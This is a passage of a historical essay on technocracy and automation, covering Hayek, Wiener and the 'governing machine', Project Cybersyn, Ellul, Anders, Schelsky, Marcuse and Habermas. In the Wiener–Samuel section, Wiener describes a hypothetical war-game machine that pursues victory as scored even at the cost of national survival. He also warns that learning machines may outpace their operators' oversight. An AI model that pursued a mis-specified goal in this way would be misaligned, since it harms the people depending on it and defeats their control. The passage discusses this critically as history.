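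Hayek was concerned more with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" than with scientific knowledge, which he allowed a panel of experts might handle well. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses have just come free. Such facts matter for only a few days. People also can't send them to a planning board as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision.

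The man on the spot cannot see the rest of the economy, so Hayek relied on prices to inform him. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises. Tin users become more sparing, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. Hayek compared a producer watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials. Energy certificates would not have signalled the shortage, because the energy needed to smelt a ton of tin does not change when a mine elsewhere shuts.

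Hayek's point about statistics has held up least well. In 1945 a planner had to combine steel of different grades and in different towns into one total, because no office could handle the separate entries. A database can now record every bar separately, and a shipping line can track the empty space on each of its ships as it sails. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argue on such grounds, in *Information and Economics: A Critique of Hayek*, that modern computers and telecommunications make detailed planning feasible. They have a good case for knowledge that somebody could write down and has no reason to hide.

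Much of what Hayek described does not meet those conditions. A mechanic may not know that a part from one machine will fix another until she tries it, and a tenant may not know what he would give up for a shorter journey to work until he sees two flats side by side. Records of past purchases show only what people chose from what was on offer. People also hide what they know. A factory manager who expects a higher quota if he admits to spare capacity will conceal it, and a faster computer will not correct the false figure. Weber similarly thought that business interests were the only group with greater expertise than officials, because a firm loses money through its mistakes and can conceal its books.

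Hayek's argument is also a weaker defence of human decision-making than it seems. He showed why decisions should lie with whoever has the local knowledge, and in 1945 that meant a person. Now a program that tracks a warehouse's stock and bargains with suppliers would have that knowledge. An economy of such programs, trading at market prices, could meet Hayek's requirements very well while leaving people with hardly any decisions to make.

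### The governing machine

The idea of government by computer appeared in the press almost as soon as computers existed. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Cybernetics*, his book on control and communication in animals and machines, in October 1948. On 28 December *Le Monde* published a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar whom Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* describes as trained in mathematical logic. The review was headed "Towards the governing machine…". Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, notes that hardly any true computers existed at the time. A prototype in Manchester had first run that June.

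Dubarle's text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), starts from machines that existed or seemed near: gun directors that predicted where an aircraft would be, a device to run a postal cheque office, and a passable chess player. He then imagines a machine that collects data on production, markets and opinion, works out what people will probably do next and picks the state's best response. He takes the mathematics from John von Neumann's game theory, which studies the best strategy for a player whose result depends on what the others do. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game. It could, without violence, offer everybody else a choice between quick ruin and cooperation with the plan.

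The serious obstacle, Dubarle thought, was that the rules of politics, unlike those of chess, change during play, partly because people react to how the game is going. If a government forecasts a bread shortage, shoppers will clear the shelves, and the forecast itself will have changed the supply. He pointed to the previous month's American election, in which the Gallup poll had wrongly predicted that President Truman would lose. He could find only two ways to keep such a system stable. Either most players are too ignorant to react, and skilled players exploit them, or most players agree to leave the decisions to a privileged few. Both marginalise most people, and on this reasoning a governing machine inherently reduces people's influence, because it predicts them better the less they act for themselves.

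Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book that he revised in 1954, but he saw a different danger. He feared that one person or group would use the machine to control everybody else, not that it would seize control itself, since it was "far too crude and imperfect" to show a thousandth of a person's independent purpose. Leaders might not even need the machine, because they could control populations with techniques as narrow as a machine's. Wiener thought both sides in the Cold War already had a governing machine of this sort, in the staffs who planned policy as a game against an opponent.

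Wiener extended the point to organisations generally. When people serve in one as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it hardly matters that they are flesh and blood. Ford's assembly lines absorbed workers in the same way, and Wiener saw a forerunner of this absorption in Butler's *Erewhon*.

In France, engineers and administrators took up the idea of the governing machine with much less alarm. Triclot argues that, without the fears attached to it, the idea became one of the main French views of what a computer was for: the rational management of organisations. The French pioneer Louis Couffignal modelled his calculator on an office of human computers and said the task was mainly to organise work. Dubarle himself later served on a committee of the French operational research society. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the national school for senior civil servants, reported in *Le Monde* that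 by 1980 France had 120,000 automated files and that the average citizen appeared in about two hundred of them. He sided with Wiener, writing that such machines make their owners more effective but no wiser, and that people still choose the questions. Present-day disputes about automated welfare and policing decisions raise the same issue.

### Wiener and Samuel on control

By 1960 Wiener had become more worried about the machines themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) wrote that learning machines might develop unforeseen strategies at rates that would baffle their programmers. One of his examples was a draughts program that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM.

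Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything such a machine did, but he argued that this could happen too late. A driver who learns about a bend after the car has left the road can't use the information. If a machine acts faster than its operators can judge what it is doing, they can only control it through the purpose they gave it at the start, so that purpose needs to be the one they really want. He described a machine trained on war games that, without any technical mistake by the programmer or rebellion by the machine, would pursue victory as the rules scored it, even at the cost of national survival.

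Samuel answered in the same journal that September, in an article he called a refutation. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or derived from them by rules the programmer supplied. He held that no amount of development could take a machine from carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, to having wishes of its own.

Wiener's argument does not require a machine with ambitions, which is the idea Samuel's reply counters. Wiener's war machine has exactly the goal it was given. Samuel's own program illustrates the point, since he had written every rule by which it learned but still could not predict its next move or stop it from winning. He also allowed for an exception, writing that networks of artificial neurons whose internal connections nobody knew would be unpredictable and might be dangerous, and that he and Wiener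 would both have to reconsider if such networks ever became practical. The largest in 1960 were closer to a flatworm than to a human brain, but today's leading AI systems are networks of this kind.

### Chile's Project Cybersyn

The closest anyone came to building a governing machine in this period was in Chile. Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over a large part of the country's industry, and in July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development agency, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help running it. Beer had spent years applying Wiener's cybernetics to companies. The historian Eden Medina recounts their project in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

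Cybersyn had four parts. A network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone-style lines, connected state factories to Santiago. A statistical program compared each factory's daily figures, such as output, stocks of raw material and absenteeism, with the levels expected from its recent record. A simulator was meant for testing economic policies. The fourth part was an operations room with seven swivel chairs, buttons in the armrests and screens around the walls.

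Beer's design limited what reached the centre. When the program detected an unusual figure, it was to warn the factory first. The next level up would hear of it only if the factory failed to fix the trouble within an agreed time. In this respect the design was closer to Hayek than to Scott, because it left most problems with the man on the spot. It had no equivalent of prices, however, so it could show a ministry that a mill was short of cotton but not whether the cotton would do more good elsewhere.

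In October 1972 truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike, and shopkeepers and many professionals joined them. Chile moved most of its goods by road, so the strike threatened to cut off food and fuel. Flores and his colleagues used the telex network to coordinate supplies from a command centre. Factories and local offices reported shortages, blocked roads and trucks whose drivers would still work, and the centre's staff matched the available trucks to the shortages and open roads. Telex traffic reached about 2,000 messages a day. By one official's later recollection, the government kept Santiago supplied with some 200 trucks while about 40,000 drivers were out. The network was only part of the effort, since workers also kept factories open and organised deliveries themselves.

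The computer played almost no part in this. Telex, a technology of the 1930s, let people share information quickly, and officials in the command centre decided where the trucks went. Allende ended the strike in November by bringing military officers into his cabinet. The operations room was not yet finished. Beer's team completed a prototype soon afterwards, but nobody ever ran the economy from it. Beer had wanted workers to help build the models of their own factories, but Medina found that the engineers dealt mostly with managers.

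The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. The ministries went on working under the new rulers, as Weber would have expected. Cybersyn was too new and too dependent on the people who had made it to do the same. The military abandoned the project, and Flores spent three years in prison.

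## Ellul and Anders on humans falling behind their technology, from 1954

Jacques Ellul, a historian of law at the University of Bordeaux, argued in *La Technique* (1954, published in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*) that nobody could run a technical society. Scott, Burnham and Beer disagreed about who should run one, but they all assumed that somebody could. Ellul thought that efficient methods had come to determine what people did, and that experts had no more say than anyone else. In 1956 Günther Anders, a German philosopher living in Vienna, complained instead that people could no longer imagine or feel the effects of the things they made.

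Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, recounts that Ellul served on Bordeaux's city council for less than a year after the war and concluded that politicians were powerless against the government's own bureaucracy. Weber had come close to saying the same, but he thought that officials gained the power their rulers lost, while Ellul came to think that nobody gained it.

### What Ellul meant by technique

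Ellul defined technique as all the methods, in any activity, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency". These include machines, but also filing systems, sales courses and advertising campaigns. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, divides the idea into physical technology, organisation and a habit of thinking in terms of goals and means. He treats it as an extension of Weber's theory of rationalisation, according to which people increasingly act by calculating how to reach a goal rather than from custom, values or feeling.

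Ellul argued that machines at first fitted badly into the society that invented them. Factories needed large numbers of workers living nearby, so housing went up around the factories, and planners later laid out streets for the traffic. Technique, for Ellul, was the process by which society reshaped itself to suit its machines. He thought it took over in the nineteenth century because several conditions came together, including a growing population and a large stock of scientific knowledge. Perhaps the most important was what he called social plasticity. As families, villages and religious taboos weakened, people became free to move to wherever industry needed workers, and industrial work then loosened those ties further.

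### The seven traits in a school test

Ellul gave technique seven traits. Matlack illustrates the general idea with standardised tests in American schools, and the example can be extended to cover all seven. A school district that wants to know how well its pupils read could send inspectors to listen to them, but inspectors are expensive and often disagree. A printed test gives every pupil the same questions, and a machine can mark it. The test replaces a teacher's impression with an explicit standard procedure, which Ellul called *rationality*. It also replaces natural conditions with manufactured ones, which he called *artificiality*. A child who used to read aloud to an adult now fills in boxes on a sheet. Ellul spent little time on these two traits because he thought other writers had covered them well enough.

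*Automatism* means that the most efficient method prevails without anybody really choosing it. Once the district knows what each method costs and how consistent its results are, the choice follows from the comparison. An official who still preferred inspectors would have to defend paying more for less consistent figures.

*Self-augmentation* means that techniques multiply, because each one makes others possible and creates problems that people use more techniques to solve. Teachers start drilling pupils on old test questions, so the district pays for new ones every year. Schools in poor areas get low scores, so statisticians build models that adjust for family income. A few teachers alter the answer sheets, and a company sells software to catch them. Nobody plans this growth, but at each step more people make their living from testing.

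Ellul used *wholeness* to mean that all techniques share a common character, so a method for ranking schools will also work for hospitals or police forces. *Universalism* was his term for the spread of technique across the world. For example, about 80 countries and regional economies took part in the 2022 round of PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds.

The theory gets most of its force from the trait of *autonomy*. Ellul held that technique is a closed system that follows its own laws and "accepts no limitation" from morality or politics. By this stage, legislation refers to the test scores, publishers depend on selling the tests, and analysts depend on the data. Parents who object cannot find any one person with the power to stop the testing. Schools now aim for better scores, whatever their original purpose was.

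Suppose the state's governor has to decide which test to buy. A panel of experts compares price and reliability and reports that one test is best. The governor could refuse, but would need a reason strong enough to outweigh the measurements, and so usually accepts their recommendation. The experts have not made a choice either, since competent colleagues with the same figures would have given the same answer. Ellul denied that picking the most efficient option counts as choosing, because a machine could do it. His theory is bleaker than a theory of technocracy because his experts have no discretion, whereas Weber's officials could use what they knew to get their way.

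### Whether anything could prove Ellul wrong

The argument assumes that one method is the most efficient, but a method can only be efficient at achieving a particular goal. The printed test is the cheapest way to get comparable scores. If the district wanted children who read for pleasure, the inspectors might serve it better. Somebody made a political decision to put comparable scores first. Langdon Winner and Andrew Feenberg later developed this kind of reply at length. Ellul could answer that people soon lose sight of the original aim once a technique is in place. This does happen, though not always permanently. The University of California stopped considering the SAT, a standard admissions test, in 2021. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology suspended its SAT requirement during the pandemic, then restored it in 2022 because it found that the scores helped to predict how students would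 cope with its courses.

Ellul's theory fits both decisions, since MIT gave in to the more efficient method and California exchanged one way of sorting applicants for another. But a theory that fits whatever a university does can't predict what the next one will do. Critics raised similar objections early. At a conference in California in 1962, Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that Ellul's concept was too broad, and a sociologist who reviewed the book complained that its thesis was largely true by definition. Ellul's examples added to the problem, since he presented jazz, professional sport and Montessori schools as ways of adapting people to technical society. Matlack calls such claims "rotten sociology" if read literally, but he thinks Ellul may have been exaggerating on purpose to show where a tendency led.

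Ellul held that industry and the armed forces adopted automation because it had become possible, and that the economic and political reasons came afterwards. If possibility were usually enough, we would expect someone to have cloned a human being by now, since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Instead, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. A defender of Ellul might say that cloning is not an efficient way to do anything people want done. That may be true, but it would mean that what people want still affects which technologies they adopt.

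Elwell rates Ellul's theory more highly, arguing that it has held up well for sixty years. He points to the growth of corporations and government agencies, and of their means of watching and persuading people. That growth is real, and it is good evidence that large organisations have gained power over individuals, but poor evidence that technique is autonomous. The organisations Elwell describes use techniques to pursue their own goals, which means somebody is directing those techniques.

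Ellul denied being a fatalist. In the foreword he called the book an extrapolation that events might prove false, and said that things would go as he described "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself". He also wrote books of Protestant theology about freedom and hope, which he meant as the other half of the argument, and complained that nobody read the two together. His actions support his denial, since he helped Jewish families hide during the German occupation, often by arranging forged papers, and later campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism. The charge of fatalism fits the book better, because in it he says that individual acts have no influence on social mechanisms at present, and does not explain how individually powerless people could assert themselves together.

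A later version of the list of traits, in the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, adds that technique cannot yet control its own errors. In engineering terms, it lacks feedback, which lets a thermostat turn off the heating when a room is too hot. This fits the school example, where the testing system would not detect that children had stopped enjoying books. It also weakens the claim that technique is autonomous, because any correction must then come from people outside it.

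### Anders and the Promethean gap

In his last chapter Ellul remarked that scientists' power had far outgrown their capacity to judge what they were doing with it. Anders built a philosophy around a similar gap. He was born Günther Stern in 1902, studied under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, fled the Nazis in 1933 and spent fourteen years in the United States. He dedicated his main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), to his father, the psychologist William Stern, whom the Nazis had driven out of Germany. Anders describes the book as a set of sad pages about the devastation of the human being. The first full English translation, by Christopher John Müller, came out only in 2025, as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. "Antiquatedness" would be more literal, as Pollman points out in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, but it is awkward English.

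The Political Theology Network's *Promethean Speculations* explains that Anders's title is a paradox because humans are normally the measure of what is obsolete. Anders thought that people had begun to measure themselves against their products and to conclude that they fell short. This is compatible with Danaher's definition of obsolescence.

Anders started from the idea that each human faculty has its own capacity. He thought the power to make things had outgrown all limits, while the powers to imagine, feel and take responsibility had stayed about the same. He called the difference the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods and gave it to humanity. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, sets out the four forms the gap takes in Müller's translation.

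One form of the gap is between making and imagining. Engineers can build a hydrogen bomb and calculate its yield, but they cannot picture what it would do to a city full of people. The German words for production and imagination, *Herstellung* and *Vorstellung*, differ by only a few letters. A related gap is between doing and feeling. An air force can kill hundreds of thousands of people in a night, but nobody can feel that much grief or remorse.

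Anders saw another gap between knowledge and conscience. A clerk at a poison gas factory may know what the gas is for and still sleep soundly, because the clerk only fills in delivery notes. The Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* connects the whole idea to responsibility, arguing that people do not feel answerable for their actions when they cannot imagine the results. Finally, Anders described a gap between the device and the human body, which is poorly suited to the machines it has to work with. A fighter aircraft, for instance, can turn so sharply that its pilot blacks out.

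Marx had argued that a society's ideas lag behind changes in its economy, and Anders saw this as one case of a much wider pattern. He thought the gap affected people of every rank.

Anders's claim about feeling is easy to believe, but the limit he describes has less to do with modern technology than he suggests. Someone who reads that an earthquake killed 50,000 people does not feel ten times worse than if it had killed 5,000. Armies with swords also killed more people than anyone could mourn. Bombs made this limit more dangerous by letting fewer people kill as many, from farther away.

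People can also act responsibly without feeling very much. An engineer who cannot picture a bridge collapsing will still design it to carry several times the expected load, because the building code requires it. Rules and calculations can partly replace imagination, if somebody has thought to write them down. Anders distrusted this solution because he believed that calculation left out exactly what mattered. He meant his story about General MacArthur to prove this.

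### Shame at having been born

The first essay in Anders's book begins in California during the Second World War, when he visited an exhibition of new machines with a friend he calls T. As the demonstrations went on, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of how clumsy and old-fashioned his hands were beside machines that worked perfectly.

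Anders called this feeling Promethean shame. Müller translated the essay separately in *Prometheanism* (2016), nine years before the rest of the book. Anders thought T. was ashamed, at bottom, that he had been born and not made. An engineer designs a product for its purpose and can improve the next model. If a light bulb fails, an identical one from the same blueprint replaces it, which gives products a sort of immortality that Anders named "industrial Platonism". A person comes from a messy biological process, wears out and has no spare. Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* arranges the argument in three stages. People lose control of the means of production, then feel "shame at not being a thing", and finally see themselves as inferior to the things they have made.

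In an essay reposted as Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame*, the technology writer Nicholas Carr explains why Anders didn't think people would be proud of machines just because humans made them. Hardly anybody has made any of the products around them. Industrial systems do so much of the designing and manufacturing that a telephone or a car is already finished when its owner first sees it, and it seems to come from somewhere else.

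Anders explained what Americans called "human engineering" as an attempt by ashamed people to improve themselves. In his account, researchers expose the body to extremes of pressure, heat or acceleration to find out how far they can push it, as if it were a faulty component holding back the rest of the machine. He called leaving the human condition behind in this way "the climax of all possible dehumanisation".

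There was plenty of such research. In December 1954 John Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, rode a rocket sled to 632 miles an hour and came to a stop in 1.4 seconds. But Stapp did this to design better harnesses and ejection seats, and he later campaigned for seat belts in cars. Most of what Americans called human engineering likewise studied the body's limits so that designers could fit machines to people, by putting a dial where a pilot could read it or a lever where an arm could reach it. Anders described the field as though it only fitted people to machines.

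His evidence for the shame is also thin, since T. may have acted as he did because he was bored or cold. Fuchs notes that Anders openly used exaggeration as a method, so the essay is better read as a description of something people can feel than as a report of how many feel it. Fuchs finds the clearest modern case in the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects tiny robots to rebuild the body and computers to take over from the brain. Fuchs fears that under capitalism such techniques would be used to perfect and immortalise a ruling class. That worry is reasonable, but neither Kurzweil nor Bernal, who imagined brains housed in cylinders, wrote as if he were ashamed of himself. People may want stronger bodies for the same reason they want spectacles. Anders was guessing at a motive, as Orwell was when he attributed Burnham's forecasts to power worship.

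### General MacArthur and the electronic brain

Anders uses the example of Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War. In the Political Theology Network's retelling, *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, the authorities took strategic decisions away from the general and gave them to an "electronic brain". The machine could use only data that did not offer "any resistance to quantification", so it counted the killing of people and the ruin of whole countries as profit or loss. In Fuchs's retelling, MacArthur himself feeds the data into the computer to find out whether the United States should intervene in Korea. The first version, in which he loses his power to a machine, suits Anders's argument better because the story is about a humiliation.

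Neither version matches the historical record, in which people made the decisions at every documented step. President Truman, not MacArthur, decided whether to intervene, within a week of the North Korean invasion in June 1950, while MacArthur was at his headquarters in Tokyo. After China entered the war that autumn, MacArthur pressed for attacks on Chinese territory, and Truman refused because he feared a much larger war. In April 1951 a Republican leader read out in Congress a letter from MacArthur criticising this policy. Truman consulted his closest advisers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that MacArthur should go, and Truman dismissed him on 11 April.

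The dates do not rule out a computer. NIST's *Computer Development at the National Bureau of Standards* records that the Bureau's machine, SEAC, began useful work in May 1950, a month before the war. The Air Force had helped pay for it because it wanted help with planning supplies. Somebody may well have run figures about Korea on a computer, but that would not mean a machine made the final decision. MacArthur does not seem to have resented computers, since in 1952 he became chairman of Remington Rand, the company that sold the UNIVAC.

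The real episode fits poorly with the arguments of both Anders and Ellul. Truman, an elected politician, overruled MacArthur, the country's most famous military expert, on a question of war. He did so for political reasons and lost some popularity as a result. If technical calculation had already replaced political judgement by 1951, it would probably have shown in a decision like this one.

The general point doesn't depend on the story. Anyone who uses a calculation to answer a question has to decide which considerations to include, and those that are hard to count tend to be left out. A staff officer calculating by hand can make the same mistake, but a computer makes the result seem impartial. That makes the omission harder to notice and helps the people who chose the inputs avoid blame.

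### Whether the fault lies with machines or with capitalism

Anders used the phrase "technocratic totalitarianism" for a society in which machines and their requirements shape everybody's life, whoever is in government. He thought it began at work. He called the workplace "the birthplace of the conformist", though many Marxists had hoped that factories would teach workers solidarity. He described what happened there as *Gleichschaltung*, the Nazis' word for bringing institutions into line. Radio and television continued the process at home. Anders compared the audience to homeworkers whose job is to turn themselves into mass consumers, and who pay for the equipment instead of receiving a wage.

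In this account people are both absorbed and sidelined, and parts of it are persuasive. But "totalitarianism" is a strange word for it, especially from a man who had escaped a totalitarian state. Viewers could switch off the set, and workers could join a union or vote for another party, without expecting to be arrested.

Dawsey, a socialist who admires Anders, objects that Anders blames mechanisation for what capitalism does. An assembly line runs at a given speed because that speed makes the owner more money. If everybody suffers equally from a general failure of imagination, nobody in particular is responsible, and it becomes hard to say who might resist. Anders already had an answer, which was that it is absurd to separate "a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one", since a hydrogen bomb would kill the owner and the workers alike.

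That answer works for the victims of the bomb, but not for the people who control it. Everybody within range is equally exposed, but only a handful of people decide whether to use it, so the bomb divides humanity into the powerful and the powerless more sharply than any factory did. The answer also fits Anders's other examples poorly. When a machine replaces half the workers in a mill, the owner and the workers are in very different positions.

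The Soviet example is a better defence of Anders. The Soviet Union had abolished private ownership of industry but still had assembly lines, television and hydrogen bombs. Anders wrote that human beings were being transformed by their own products in both East and West, and Ellul also thought that technique played much the same part in each. This is evidence against blaming private owners for everything, but it does not quite show that the machines were responsible. Soviet leaders had imported American factory methods and built their bombs to keep up with a rival, so competition between states would explain the resemblance without a law of technology.

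Fuchs disagrees with Dawsey about what Anders believed. Fuchs reads Anders as a critic of capitalism who thought society shapes technology as much as technology shapes society. They differ partly because Dawsey uses only the 1956 volume, while Fuchs also draws on the second, published in 1980, where Anders wrote more about advertising and the social conflicts built into technology. Dawsey's objection therefore applies more strongly to Anders's early work than to his later work.

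Both Anders and Ellul eventually recommended restraint. In later essays Ellul called for an "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree not to do everything they are able to do. Anders wanted people to ask whether each product should exist, regardless of who owned the factory. He also thought people's capacity to feel was somewhat elastic, and proposed exercises to stretch it until they could take in what they were now able to do. Neither explained how a whole society would practice restraint while its rivals did not.

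Governments put some limits on nuclear weapons by ordinary political means. In the 1950s scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of bomb tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Few parents could imagine a nuclear war, but they could imagine their children drinking contaminated milk, and many protested. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They continued to test underground and to build bombs.

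## The dispute over whether technical necessity replaces politics, from 1961

Two years before the test-ban treaty, the West German sociologist Helmut Schelsky argued that governments were losing the freedom to make such choices. His 1961 lecture *Der Mensch in der wissenschaftlichen Zivilisation* ("Man in Scientific Civilisation") described what he called the technical state. Ellul had already argued that the most efficient method prevails without anybody choosing it. Schelsky applied this idea to government and concluded that democracy would lose its purpose even if nobody abolished it.

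### Schelsky's technical state

A modern state acts through weapons, power stations, transport networks and economic forecasts. Science keeps improving these, and a state that wants results has to use the best ones. Schelsky believed that specialists could in principle find the one best way to do any given task. A minister could then only approve it, because any other decision would be a mistake. Voters would lose their function for the same reason, since an election cannot change which dam will hold back the most water.

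Greven (1987), in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie*, quotes the central passage, in which Schelsky argues that the power of some people over others gives way to *Sachgesetzlichkeiten*, requirements of the task itself that no parliament can enact or repeal. Schelsky's experts have no more discretion than Ellul's. Howard Scott had wanted engineers to hold power, whereas Schelsky thought power itself was disappearing.

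Schelsky had once argued almost the opposite. *Berechtigung und Anmassung in der Manager-Herrschaft* (Schelsky, 1950), an essay on Burnham's managers, held that command of technical means gives nobody the right to set the ends. A chauffeur knows how to drive, but the car goes where its owner wants. By 1961 he evidently thought that the technical means determined the ends. Blätter (2011), a German political monthly, places him in a group of conservatives, including Hans Freyer, Arnold Gehlen and Ernst Forsthoff, who shaped this way of thinking in the 1950s and 1960s. A state without ideology had an obvious appeal in Germany so soon after Nazism.

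Greven, a political scientist, denies that there is one best way even in engineering, because most technical problems have several workable solutions. The one people call best is often just the most profitable under present conditions. Engineers can compare two pumps by their efficiency, but there is no common measure for comparing a quiet valley with cheap electricity. Somebody still has to decide who gets scarce goods. Greven lists decisions that West Germans were then fighting over, such as abortion law, membership of NATO and whether a new type of reactor at Kalkar should start up, and finds no technical requirement that could settle any of them.

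Builders finished the West German reactor at Kalkar in the mid-1980s at a cost of about 7 billion marks, but the state government would not license it, and the federal government gave up in 1991. A defender of Schelsky could say that the reactor was a bad investment anyway, because uranium had stayed cheap. But the physics was the same in Austria, where people voted in 1978, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and in France, which went on to get about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

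Schelsky could cite as evidence any policy that governments of opposite parties keep adopting once they have the same facts. For example, every country on the continental European grid runs it at 50 hertz, and no party campaigns to change that. His theory works for decisions like this, where everyone shares the goal and mistakes soon show, but it fails where people want different things, as they do in most of politics.

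*Schelskys Theorie des technischen Staates* (1987), a paper from the same sociology congress as Greven's, credits Schelsky's theory with drawing attention to why people so readily accept claims of technical necessity. It suggests that people's fascination with technology makes them more willing to regard technical decisions as legitimate.

### Marcuse on what counts as reasonable

Herbert Marcuse, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis for the United States, had already offered a fuller explanation in *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* (1941). He argued that technology had changed what people meant by reason. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, champions of the individual understood reason as the ability to work out one's own standards and judge society by them. Large-scale industry replaced this with what he called technological rationality, in which a reasonable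 person finds the best means to a goal that somebody else has set.

Marcuse's example is a man driving to a distant place. The man picks his route from a highway map, and signs show him where to turn, where to stop for a drink and which view to admire. Others have done his thinking for him, "and perhaps for the better", since he arrives safely and in comfort. He would look like a crank if he insisted on finding his own way. Marcuse thought all of modern life had become like this. In his view, people gave up their freedom because going along really was sensible, so protest came to seem irrational as well as hopeless.

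Marcuse found the same idea in Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management. Taylor promised that in a well-run factory "the government of fact and law" would replace "the rule of force and opinion", and that an impartial code would settle every worker's complaint. This is Schelsky's technical state on a small scale, with the same weakness, because the managers collected the facts and wrote the code.

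In 1941 Marcuse still thought that technology could serve freedom as easily as oppression. He argued that rationalised work was narrowing the real differences in skill between those who gave orders and those who took them, so that the division between them depended more and more on power. By 1964 he was gloomier. In *One Dimensional Man* he wrote that "technological rationality has become political rationality", and described a system that absorbs or repels every alternative. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who had been his student, argues in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology* that Marcuse mixes two arguments in the book, sometimes blaming capitalism for shaping technology to its purposes and sometimes blaming technical reason as such. A different society could use much the same science well if capitalism is to blame, but not if technical reason is.

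Marcuse's theory implies that opposition will either fail or become part of what it opposed. He pointed to American trade unions, which Veblen had accused of becoming businesses that kept up the price of labour. In December 1964 a student speaker at Berkeley urged a crowd to put their bodies upon the gears of the machine and make it stop. The political theorist Langdon Winner recalls the speech in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and traces his interest in the book's subject to it. Protests followed across America and Europe, and many of the students quoted Marcuse, which shows that criticism had not become unthinkable. Marcuse could reply that universities and advertisers absorbed the protesters within a few years. To judge that reply, we would need to know whether laws and institutions changed as a result of the protests, since a movement can become respectable and still get much of what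 it wanted.

### Habermas and the motorway

Jürgen Habermas, a younger philosopher from the same Frankfurt School as Marcuse, answered both men in the 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'". He distinguished two kinds of action. In purposive-rational action, a person chooses means to reach a goal and follows technical rules, such as how long to let concrete set. Such a rule is valid if it works, and anyone who breaks it fails. In communicative interaction, people deal with one another under shared norms, such as keeping a promise. A norm is valid if the people it affects understand and accept it, and anyone who breaks it is blamed or punished. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand, but technical rules can't settle whether a village should give up its common to make room for it.

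Habermas rejected Marcuse's occasional hope for a different kind of technology. He thought technology extended purposive-rational action, the choice of effective means to a given end, which people will need as long as they have to work. He objected to treating questions about how to live together as technical questions of this kind. After the war, Western governments became responsible for keeping economies growing and preventing slumps. Officials could present this as work for specialists, which left the public with little to discuss. *Technocracy and Depoliticization of the Public Sphere According to Habermas* treats this loss of public debate as his central complaint.

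Habermas called the belief in technical necessity an ideology, though he did not think it wholly false. Growth does depend on research, and a finance minister who ignores economists may well cause a recession. The mistake is to infer that experts can also settle who should benefit from the growth and what it is for. His publisher, Suhrkamp, says on its page for the collection *Technology and Science as »Ideology«* that he wanted to bring technical control back under the consensus of the people who act and negotiate.

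Another essay in the collection, first published in 1963, describes three ways politicians can use experts. Suppose a town council wants a motorway. A route through a wood would cost €200 million and save drivers 40 million hours over its lifetime. A longer route around the wood would cost €250 million and save 36 million hours.

Under the *decisionist* model, which Habermas took from Weber, politicians set the goals and experts find the means. The council says it wants faster journeys and wants to keep the wood, so the engineers recommend the longer route. But the council chose its goals before it knew what achieving them would require or what else was possible. *Science for policy and the scientification of politics*, a set of lecture slides, summarizes Habermas's objection as the "abstract separation of values and techniques".

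Under Schelsky's *technocratic* model, the engineers value each hour at €10. The route through the wood then yields a net benefit of €200 million, against €110 million for the route around it, so the council approves the route through the wood. This looks like arithmetic, but it is still a political choice because the result depends on prices that somebody chose. The engineers have valued the wood at nothing, and if it is worth more than €90 million, the longer route is better. If an hour is worth only €5, the route through the wood merely breaks even and the other loses €70 million, so there is no case for building either.

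Habermas preferred a *pragmatist* model, in which experts, politicians and the public question one another and both goals and means can change. Under this model, the engineers mention that a tunnel under the wood would add €60 million to the cost of the shorter route. At €10 an hour, the route with the tunnel has a net benefit of €140 million, more than the route around the wood. Hardly anyone had demanded a tunnel, because nobody knew it was affordable. The engineers learn that residents mind lorries at night most, which the council could ban without building anything.

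A British case supports him. In the 1970s objectors to two motorways near Birmingham asked to cross-examine officials about their method of forecasting traffic, and the inspector refused. In 1980 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the refusal, ruling that the method was part of national policy. The judges thus accepted that the calculation was political but kept it out of the public inquiry. In 1994 a government advisory committee confirmed the objectors' long-standing claim that new roads generate extra traffic, which official appraisals had usually left out, though it took specialists to establish how large the effect was.

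The pragmatist model is hard to carry out. Discussion takes time, articulate people tend to dominate it, and even after it somebody will still have to live beside the road. Greven doubts that any procedure can reliably turn such conflicts into agreement. He also thinks Habermas conceded too much to Schelsky. Habermas later treated the economy and the administration as a "system" with its own technical logic, and Greven objects that this protects them from the questions Habermas wanted citizens to ask.

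### Mumford's megamachine

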